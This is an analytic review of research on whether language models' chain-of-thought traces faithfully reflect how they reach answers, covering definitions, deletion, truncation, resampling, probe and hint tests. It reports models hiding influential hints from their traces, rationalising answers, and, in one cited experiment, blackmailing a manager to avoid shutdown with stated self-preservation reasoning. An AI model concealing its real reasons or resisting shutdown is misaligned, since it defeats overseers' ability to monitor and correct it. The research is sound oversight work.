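- Soundness: the reasoning meets the standards of its field, such as logic or law.

They illustrate causal dependence with a question about the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model copies this sum into its last step and answers 32. Editing the copied line in the trace might well change the answer, so the example doesn't clearly show a failure of causal dependence. The trace's more obvious fault is that it is incomplete, because it doesn't mention where the sum came from.

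Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a rival list with three conditions, which they state mathematically. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Someone who sees only the trace has little uncertainty left about the answer.
- Completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
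- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so changing the trace changes the answer.

None of these implies the others. A trace can point clearly to an answer that the model took straight from the prompt, in which case the trace is sufficient but not necessary. A trace can also influence the answer but omit something in the prompt that influenced the answer too. None of these requires the reasoning to be good.

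Researchers who agree on a definition can still disagree about how to measure it. Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions with a planted hint, counting only cases where the hint changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%, yet the DeepSeek model scored higher on one of their measures of necessity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, makes the general point that nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers use substitutes that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary.

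### Four hard cases

The conditions of Barez and colleagues come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Relevance | Dependence | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes each suffice, and the trace gives one | Fails if tested by deletion | Fails if tested by deletion | Unclear | Met |
| Recalled diagnosis with a textbook justification | Fails | Fails | Fails | Met |
| Error silently corrected later | Fails | Can be met | Fails | Fails |
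| Honest but mistaken reasoning | Met | Met | Met | Fails |

Suppose the model works through the five steps on warfarin and also recognises the pair of drugs from its training data, and either alone would have been enough to produce C. Deleting step 4 would then leave the answer unchanged, and Barez and colleagues conclude from similar examples that such a step violates causal relevance. But removing only the recognition would also leave the answer unchanged. The test must therefore be wrong here, because it implies that neither route mattered and that a trace mentioning neither would be complete.

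The problem arises from removing only one factor at a time. If a researcher blocked the recognition first and then deleted step 4, the answer would change. A correct causal abstraction would join both routes with an "or", so a trace that includes only one of them accurately describes part of the process. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish this kind of non-exhaustive trace from an incomplete description of a single route, but they concede that their measure cannot tell the two apart.

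In the recalled diagnosis, an example from Barez and colleagues, a model copies a correct diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is sound and would satisfy a doctor, but it meets none of the other conditions. If a new patient resembled the stored case but took an antibiotic that hardly affects warfarin, the textbook reasoning would lead away from C, but the model might still choose C because of the resemblance. In practice, a model reads its own trace before it answers, so the textbook steps may also have some influence on the answer, which would then come by two routes.

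The triangle trace that gives the hypotenuse first as 16 and later as 13 is an example of silent correction. For Barez and colleagues, it violates relevance, completeness and soundness. It may still satisfy dependence, since working out the hypotenuse is a step towards the answer even when the written value is wrong. Readers can spot this fault without access to the model because the two lines contradict each other, but a recalled diagnosis leaves no such contradiction in the text.

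Reasoning can also be honest but mistaken. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the antibiotic speeds up the breakdown of warfarin. It writes this down, rejects C for that reason and picks D. If the false claim led it to pick D, the trace is an accurate account of bad reasoning, and a pharmacist who reads it will find the mistake.

### Whether soundness belongs in the list

The mistaken trace is unfaithful if soundness is a condition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it is. In the July 2025 version of their paper, they required a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate about the model. In the November 2026 version, they say soundness is "not a strict requirement", since a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a paragraph later they still call the four conditions "jointly necessary". The one-sentence definition that follows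 requires only that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate.

That last definition is better. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that an explanation must work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers. Barez and colleagues defend soundness because people sometimes want a model whose decisions follow sound, understandable steps. But a faithful trace might show that the model doesn't reason that way. Combining faithfulness and soundness also hides what needs fixing. If a trace faithfully reports bad reasoning, the model needs to be better informed, but if the trace is sound and had nothing to do with the answer, we need another way to find out how the model works.

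### The argument against relying on a trace alone

The central argument of Barez and colleagues has four premises:

1. A trace explains an answer only if it correctly describes the important causes of that answer.
2. Experiments have found many traces that do not, and the failures follow recognisable patterns.
3. A reader usually cannot tell from the text which traces these are.
4. People nevertheless use traces as explanations, including in fields where mistakes are costly.

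*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* concludes that a trace is not enough to explain an answer without further verification, and that anyone who presents it as an explanation should report the results of such checks. This conclusion is milder than the title, because it allows that a trace can be an explanation, or part of one, once other methods have confirmed it.

The second premise has attracted the most criticism. Much of the evidence comes from hint tests, which classify a trace as unfaithful if it omits a planted cue that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava object that text has to compress a computation spread across the whole network, so an omission may make a trace incomplete rather than unfaithful. The disagreement is partly about the definition of "faithful", since Barez and colleagues include completeness among their conditions. A cue that changed the answer is also hard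 to dismiss as a detail. Still, a trace that omits the cue may describe the rest of the process correctly, and labeling the whole trace "unfaithful" obscures that.

Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is a dangerous risk. That risk is a good reason to check traces before relying on them, but it is little evidence of how often they are unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that every method of explanation has counterexamples. A doctor would need to know the failure rate on medical questions, and Barez and colleagues recommend estimating faithfulness for each task.

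Another objection is that a partial or even invented account can be useful. When a model recalls a diagnosis and then gives a textbook justification for it, the justification helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues answer that it may also lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors in how the model reaches its diagnoses. A doctor who can confirm every step does not need the trace to be faithful, but one who can't has to trust the model, and the quality of the textbook reasoning is poor evidence that the model deserves that trust. Barez and colleagues concede that traces can help to detect misbehaviour even when they are incomplete, and that on difficult tasks the written steps may be part of the necessary computation.

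People also rationalise, which suggests that faithfulness may be too high a standard for a machine. Barez and colleagues cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. Barez and colleagues also describe studies of patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated. The hemisphere that dominates language had no access to the real cause of actions the other had started, but would explain them anyway. They caution that the resemblance to language models is only an analogy.

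They give three reasons for holding models to the higher standard. First, in critical fields, what people say can be checked against other evidence, such as documents and licences, while traces are often used without any such check. Second, training can lead a model to keep its real objectives out of the text, whereas people are not normally trained to separate their thoughts from their words. Third, it is acceptable for researchers to inspect a model's internal activity, but not a person's thoughts.

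The first reason is an argument for checking, and it applies equally to a doctor's explanation. The second is a difference of degree, since people also learn which reasons others will accept. The third is strong in principle, but outsiders cannot look inside the leading hosted models, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current tools do not scale to the most capable ones. In any case, if people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable, that does not make the trace more reliable, and it is a reason to check those accounts as well.

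### A survey of 1,000 papers

To support the fourth premise, Barez and colleagues examined how researchers use traces. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers date from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the papers by how much they relied on traces as explanations. They gave it only excerpts, up to 12,000 characters per paper, from sections such as the abstract and conclusion and from the sentences around words like "interpretability". They put papers without any such words straight into the lowest level of reliance.

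The five levels, in order, are no claim, passing rhetoric, explanations shown to readers, methods that depend on the trace, and safety arguments that depend on the trace. To separate the top two levels from the rest, GPT-4o was told to ask which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that traces do not reflect the model's computation. It placed 18.6% of the papers in the fourth level and 3.1% in the fifth, a total of 21.7%. The combined share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%), and in autonomous robotics, at 14 of 37 (38%). In law and finance it was 3 of 13 (23%), too few papers to show any difference from the average. Even the figure for medicine is imprecise, since the true share could be anywhere between about 26% and 56% if the 35 papers were a random sample of a larger literature.

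The 21.7% is probably too high as a count of papers that explicitly claim traces explain the model. One of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80%. This criterion is lenient, because a disagreement between the third and fourth levels counts as agreement even though only the fourth counts toward the 21.7%. GPT-4o also put 10 papers in the top two levels that the researcher placed lower. If it put about 22 of the 100 in those levels, as in the full set, the researcher rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used traces inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, without explicitly claiming that they explain the model. Some of those methods may still implicitly rely on the traces being faithful.

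Barez and colleagues added further automated and manual checks for the three high-stakes fields, so those figures should be more reliable than the average. The earlier version of the survey, which classified papers differently, found such claims in 244 of 1,000 papers. Its figure for medicine was similar, at 16 of 42, but its figure for autonomous systems was 17 of 27, or 63%, compared with 38% in the later version. That difference shows how much the results depend on the classification method. The survey also covers only what researchers wrote up to mid-2025, and contains no evidence about how doctors, lawyers or companies use traces in their work.

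## Whether the answer depends on the steps

An answer depends on a step of the trace if changing or removing that step would change the answer. Researchers test this with interventions, which are deliberate edits to the trace. On the warfarin question, they could do any of the following:

- Cut the trace off after step 2 and make the model answer at once.
- Insert a mistake, for instance by changing step 4 to say that the antibiotic speeds up the breakdown of warfarin, and let the model continue from there.
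- Paraphrase the steps, to see whether the answer depends on the exact wording.
- Delete one step and give the model the rest.

The deletion test gives a simple score called step necessity. If a trace has n steps, y is the answer with the whole trace and y₋ᵢ is the answer without step i, then:

step necessity = (number of steps for which y₋ᵢ ≠ y) / n

Suppose a researcher first drops step 5 of the warfarin trace, because it states the answer and the model could copy it, then removes each of the other four steps in turn. The model still answers C without step 1, 2 or 3, but switches to D without step 4, so step necessity is 1/4, or 25%. If the researcher had kept step 5, the same model might have copied C from it whenever another step was removed, and the score would have been 0/5.

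### The tests of 2023

Most later work builds on the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The tests used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters that was not reasoning-trained. It wrote steps because it was prompted to, and its traces averaged only four sentences.

In the truncation test, each trace was cut after every sentence in turn, and the model was asked for an answer. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. One question stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, and asked what share of the population own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When "24%" was changed to "20%" in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

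Lanham and colleagues summarised each test as a number between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the answer always matches the original, wherever they cut or alter the trace, and it rises as the answer differs more often.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy gain from steps (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
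| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The LogiQA row shows why dependence and contribution need separate names. The steps often changed the model's answer but barely raised its accuracy, so they must have made nearly as many answers wrong as they corrected.

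In the paraphrase test, a model that had not seen the question reworded the steps. Accuracy hardly changed, which is evidence against the original model hiding useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight sets of questions, written steps changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than they changed the largest model's answers, probably because the largest model could already answer many of the questions without the steps.

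The researchers interpreted this cautiously because they could not independently observe how the model reached its answers. They also noted that an explanation can be correct even if the model writes it after settling on an answer.

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested newer models on 100 school arithmetic problems with the most extreme form of truncation, removing all the steps. The answer changed in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. These results are unreliable, because the figure for Claude rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, with the same model, prompt and settings. More samples should make an average more precise but should not triple it, so there was probably a measurement error.

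### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran the deletion test on 16 models and up to six kinds of question. They told each model to think step by step, split its visible reply into sentences, and gave it the question and all but one of the sentences in a new prompt. They also measured sufficiency, the share of sentences that lead the model to the same answer when it gets only the question and that sentence.

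| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | Arithmetic: necessity | Arithmetic: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
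| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Across all the models, necessity ranged from 0% to 93%. On medical exam questions, deleting a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write "decorative" steps, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the answer depend on the steps.

The figures for o4-mini, which are central to that conclusion, are hard to believe. The task was to label a review positive or negative, so even a model that guessed would match its earlier answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched its earlier answer 1.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that many of its replies were empty or unreadable and the program counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty found a fault of this kind on a news classification task, where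 their first program for extracting answers gave Claude a necessity of 73% and the corrected program gave 3.5%.

The grouping of the models is also partly circular. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty placed the model outside the reinforcement-learning group because of how it behaved in their tests. The sentences they deleted came from the visible reply, so the results for hosted models such as o4-mini concern that reply and not the hidden trace.

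The low scores are more believable, but "decorative" is a poor description of some of them. Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of the arithmetic problems right when it had to answer directly and 96% when it wrote steps, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. It needed the steps for nearly all of these problems but rarely depended on any single sentence. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and take it to mean that the content of the steps doesn't matter. A simpler explanation is that written arithmetic repeats its intermediate results. If someone deletes "3 × 12 = 36", the next line, "36 + 5 = 41", still contains the 36. The last line usually contains the answer as well, and the published procedure drops very short sentences but does not mention removing longer ones that state the conclusion.

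### Cutting long traces short

Reasoning-trained models write far more than four sentences, so researchers can look for the point at which the answer stops changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and recorded the answer the model would give at that point and its confidence. They excluded problems the model could answer correctly without a trace.

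On competition mathematics, the confidence of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually jumped at a single sentence, which Scalena and colleagues call the commitment boundary. The largest rise in a trace was typically 4.6 times the next largest. Google's Gemma 4 26B reached this boundary after 13–23% of the trace, depending on the type of question, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

They then changed some of the numbers in the gpt-oss-20b traces. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and cut the trace off there, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole trace and altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it did so in 95%. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%.

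Scalena and colleagues call the later text "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This seems a little too strong, since altering half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of their runs even though the correct earlier working was still there. Much of the later text consists of checks, which leave the answer unchanged when they find no mistake but would have mattered if they had found one. Truncation cannot distinguish a useless check from one that happened to find nothing wrong.

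Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for the earliest point at which a model could stop reasoning and still answer correctly. For four models, including DeepSeek-R1, they could cut 61–93% of the steps from the end of the average correct trace. In most of their comparisons, the first step alone was enough for at least half of the traces. But they included problems that the models could solve with no trace, so these figures combine traces that were too long with traces that the model never needed. On the hardest level of competition problems, they could cut less, 46–85%. They attribute the excess to training that rewards a correct answer equally however long the trace is, as DeepSeek-R1's training did.

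### Inserting text

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) added text to traces instead of removing it. They wrote 50 requests for lists, each with one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted text into the trace, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. In the "extreme" version, the reason to avoid Einstein was that he was human and "I hate human". In the "plausible" version, it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name.

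The researchers generated 100 answers per request and condition from three models, 45,000 in all. When an answer left out the item, they asked the model why.

| Model | Included the item: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
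| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The answers clearly depended on the inserted text. The models' later explanations rarely mentioned it, especially when the inserted reason was offensive. They often gave an unrelated reason instead, such as wanting to cover a variety of fields. Someone who asks a model to explain its answer may therefore get an account that contradicts the trace.

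The experiment is less informative about ordinary steps, because the inserted sentence was in effect an order and the requests had no single right answer that could have counteracted it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) gives stronger evidence that answers depend on ordinary reasoning steps, though from only ten problems. A model could answer all ten correctly without a trace, but for each it had also written a trace that led to a wrong answer. When the researchers gave it the complete wrong trace, it repeated the wrong answer every time, so a model can evidently depend on a trace even when it doesn't need one.

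### Resampling

One objection to all these edits is that they produce traces the model would never have written. The model may correct a strange sentence as an error or ignore it, and either reaction is weak evidence of how it uses sentences it wrote itself.

Resampling avoids much of this problem by letting the model write the replacement. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) deleted a chosen sentence and everything after it from a trace, then let the model continue 100 times. They compared the resulting answers with those from 100 continuations that kept the sentence. Since the model often wrote much the same sentence again, they counted only the continuations in which the new sentence meant something different.

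On the warfarin trace, this would mean keeping steps 1 to 3 and letting the model write on, with and without step 4. If it chose C in 95% of continuations with step 4 and in 60% of those where it wrote something else instead, the step would have a large effect. Bogdan and colleagues express the effect as a divergence between two distributions of answers, which is zero if they are identical:

importance of step i = D_KL[ P(answer | a different sentence at i) ‖ P(answer | step i) ]

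They applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier idea had more effect than sentences that did calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. In sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal, which eventually gave 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a large jump in accuracy at that sentence. Truncating the trace there gave no correct answers, because the model had chosen the right method but had not yet carried it out.

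In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with handwritten edits. They used an invented office scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a manager who is about to shut them down, and inserted sentences that might discourage this, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that the researchers wrote or took from other traces had little effect on how often blackmail occurred. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Handwritten edits can therefore make a model seem less dependent on its trace than it is.

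A model may write a deleted idea again a few lines later, so they also kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect, although a reader looking for the motive would probably have picked the statements about self-preservation.

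Resampling answers only part of the objection. The replacement sentence is natural, but the rest of the trace changes with it, so the method measures a sentence's total effect on the answer rather than its direct effect. It also requires hundreds of runs per sentence and a raw trace that the researcher can continue, so outsiders cannot use it on the leading hosted models.

Editing a step may also overstate how much the answer depends on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of made-up facts, so that they could predict how changing one step should change the answer. When they rewrote the step, the model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a run with the altered step, it did so in 76.9%. They conclude that the model sometimes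 follows an edited step because it rereads the altered text. Part of the gap may come from the swapping method, though, since swapping the underlying fact in the question produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

### Reading the answer before the trace ends

If a model's answer is already fixed as C before it writes step 1, that answer may be detectable in its internal activity. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small program trained to predict the answer from that activity.

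In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b as the models worked through multiple-choice questions. They also cut the traces short and forced an answer, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read each partial trace and say which answer, if any, the model had reached. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the final answer near the start, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together.

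Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy improved over the course of the trace. A value near zero means that the two improved at about the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227. The same model may therefore settle on an answer before writing the trace for one question and work out its answer in the trace for another. Passages where the model changed course appeared mostly in responses where the probe also showed large shifts, so they were not merely stylistic.

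A probe can predict the answer from activity that doesn't cause it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested for causation in decisions about whether to call an outside tool. A probe could sometimes predict these decisions before the first word of the trace. When the researchers altered the activity along the direction the probe had found, the decision flipped in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The trace then often justified the new decision.

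Training can produce the opposite pattern. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that reasons before deciding whether to intervene or hold back. The researchers measured how well a probe predicted the decision, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.66 before the trace, barely above the 0.63 they got from the text of the question alone, and 0.98 after the trace. When a model made the same decision by answering directly, the probe scored 0.997 before any reasoning appeared.

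### When several routes lead to the same answer

Even with perfectly natural edits, deleting one route to C would not change the answer if the model had another. Both routes may be in the trace itself. In the warfarin trace, steps 2 and 3 leave only C by elimination, and step 4 gives a direct reason for it. If the model used both arguments, step necessity, not counting step 5, could be 0/4.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, deleting a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so step necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% on film reviews would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the score measures how often deleting a step changes the answer. With two routes, the model can still reach the same answer by one when the other is disrupted, so two routes can be enough for a score of zero.

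Deleting steps in groups is a more accurate test. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) point out that interchangeable steps can each score low even if the answer depends on the group. They therefore removed one step after another for as long as the answer stayed the same. Across six sets of questions and models including GPT-5, they could remove 46% of the steps on average, and the shortened trace still gave the original answer in 86% of cases. The remaining steps are sufficient together, but they may not be the only sufficient set. In the warfarin trace, the procedure might keep the elimination or the antibiotic, depending on which it removed first.

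Steps that seem to add nothing can also matter as a group. In *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026), removing the steps that made little logical progress on arithmetic problems reduced accuracy by 5.38%. Merging those steps with their neighbours instead avoided much of the loss.

An influence may also be spread across many sentences, each with only a small effect. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written after seeing a hint at a wrong answer, and gave the same model increasingly long portions of them without the hint. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually as the portions grew. Deleting sentences one at a time could miss most of this effect.

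A low score for step necessity therefore shows that the model can usually reach the same answer when any one step is removed. This is good evidence that a particular sentence was not indispensable, so a doctor should not assume that the model would have rejected C without step 4. It doesn't show that the model ignored the step, that the whole trace was useless, or that the answer was settled in advance. The evidence for that last conclusion is much stronger if the model also gives the same answer with no trace, keeps it when whole groups of steps are missing, and has internal activity from which a probe can predict it at the start.

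A high score shows that the text of the trace affects the answer, but this would also be true if the model were copying a conclusion from the second-to-last line or following a sentence that someone had inserted. It also doesn't show that the trace is complete, because an unmentioned hint in the question may have led the model to write those steps.

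## Whether the trace mentions what moved the answer

A trace discloses a factor if it mentions that factor as an influence on the answer. Deleting or editing steps can't test disclosure, because the factor that mattered may never have appeared in the trace. Suppose someone adds the cue "Her doctor suspects new liver disease" to the warfarin question, and the model switches from C to D. The trace discloses the cue if it mentions deferring to the doctor's opinion, but not if it only argues for liver disease, even if every step of that argument affected the answer.

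Normally nobody knows exactly what moved an answer, so nobody can tell whether the trace left it out. The hint test solves this by adding a known influence to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the design in 2023, with models that were not reasoning-trained. Chua and Evans (2025) write in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that models of that generation, such as GPT-3.5, justified the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion.

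### How a hint test works

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Add a cue that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D", and ask again.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switched to the cued option.
4. Search the traces for those questions for the cue. Another language model usually does this, as a judge.
5. Estimate how many of the switches would have happened without the cue.

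The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose trace mentions the cue) / (answers that switched to the cued option)

Suppose a researcher asks 500 questions, and 100 answers switch to the cued option when the cue is added. The judge finds a mention of the cue in 38 of those traces, so the raw rate is 38%. But models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, about 1–5% of the time in the tests by Chua and Evans. If 15 of the 500 answers change when the researcher simply repeats the questions, and the changes are spread evenly over the three other options, about 5 would land on the cued option by chance. The cue then accounts for about 95 switches. If none of the 5 chance switches came with a mention of the cue, the corrected rate is 38/95, or 40%.

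The correction is small here because the cue was strong. If the cue had changed only 20 answers, with 8 mentions, the correction would raise the rate from 40% to 53%. The even spread is also a poor assumption when the cue points to the correct answer, because a model that got a question wrong the first time may well get it right the second time without help. The test would then count that unaided answer as concealed use of the cue.

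The judge also needs a rule for what counts as a mention. Chua and Evans used a strict one, which requires the trace to indicate that the professor's opinion changed the answer, not just repeat the opinion. One of their questions asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The model normally chose the correct answer, Mississippian, but switched to Hohokam when the professor chose it. In one trace, the model called Mississippian the best fit and then decided to respect the professor's choice, which counts as disclosure. In another, it only asserted that the Hohokam were known for their temple mounds.

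A model could get a perfect score by mentioning every cue in every trace, even cues that did not change its answer. Chua and Evans therefore also calculated a score that penalises mentions of those cues, and the reasoning-trained models still did better than the others.

### What reasoning-trained models disclose

Chua and Evans tested three reasoning-trained models from around the start of 2025 on exam questions from MMLU. With the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence in 59% of switched answers, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model but was not reasoning-trained. The rates for other cues were much lower:

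| Cue | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the cued option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the cued option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
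| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Reasoning training thus seems to go with more disclosure, but the kind of cue matters at least as much. The last row is worrying because people often question a model's answers in ordinary use. The model may change its answer because the user objected, then justify the change only with arguments about the subject.

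In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar test by Yanda Chen and colleagues on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or invented metadata containing the answer. Others suggested misconduct, for instance by telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average across all hint types, and 41% of the time when the hint suggested misconduct. For R1, the figures were 39% and 19%.

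The traces that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Traces also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. In further experiments, the researchers trained Claude to exploit such hints, and its traces rarely disclosed that it had done so.

The 59% and 39% figures for R1 measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 59% is for a single cue, the one in the table that R1 disclosed most often. R1's average over the table's five rows is about 25%, lower than Anthropic's 39%. The two tests also used different hints and judges.

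Cornish and Rogers (2025) found an even larger spread within one study, *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles, some with a hint. R1 explicitly acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported helpful hints less than 2% of the time. It rechecked its answers significantly less often when it had a helpful hint, which shows that these hints still had an effect.

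A plausible explanation is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to deal with the conflict in writing, while a helpful hint agrees with the working and gives the model nothing to discuss. If so, traces are likely to reveal harmful hints but not the helpful ones that give readers a reason to be less confident in a correct answer. For example, if a trace reaches the diagnosis already written in the referral letter and doesn't mention the letter, a doctor can't tell whether the model reached that diagnosis independently.

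### Twelve open-weight models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 12 open-weight reasoning-trained models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 exam and graduate-level science questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong option, for a total of 41,832 runs. Five of the hints consisted of added text, and these moved the answer to the wrong option in 10,276 cases. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young excluded it from the main comparison.

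With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. Size explained little of the difference. For each of the three developers with two models in the test, the later model had the higher rate. DeepSeek's rate rose from 74.8% with R1 to 89.9% with V3.2-Speciale, and Qwen's from 56.3% with QwQ-32B to 68.3% with Qwen3.5-27B. The rate for AI2, an American research institute, rose from 56.9% with OLMo-3-7B-Think to 81.0% with OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, though the later model is more than four times the size. Three pairs are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that the low figures of early 2025 are out of date for some open-weight models.

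Disclosure again varied with the hint, from 35.5% when the prompt claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation to 79.4% for answers obtained through unauthorised access. It was 53.9% for an expert's opinion and 77.7% for hints about what an automatic grader expected. Young suggests that models have learned to flag rule-breaking but not to admit deferring to social pressure. The wording may also have contributed, because a sentence about a stolen answer key is so odd that a model might comment on it whatever its training.

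R1's 74.8% is nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young gives three likely reasons: the hints were more explicit, the hosted copy of R1 may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Young's hints were also all wrong, while some of Anthropic's were correct. Cornish and Rogers' results suggest that this difference alone could raise the rate.

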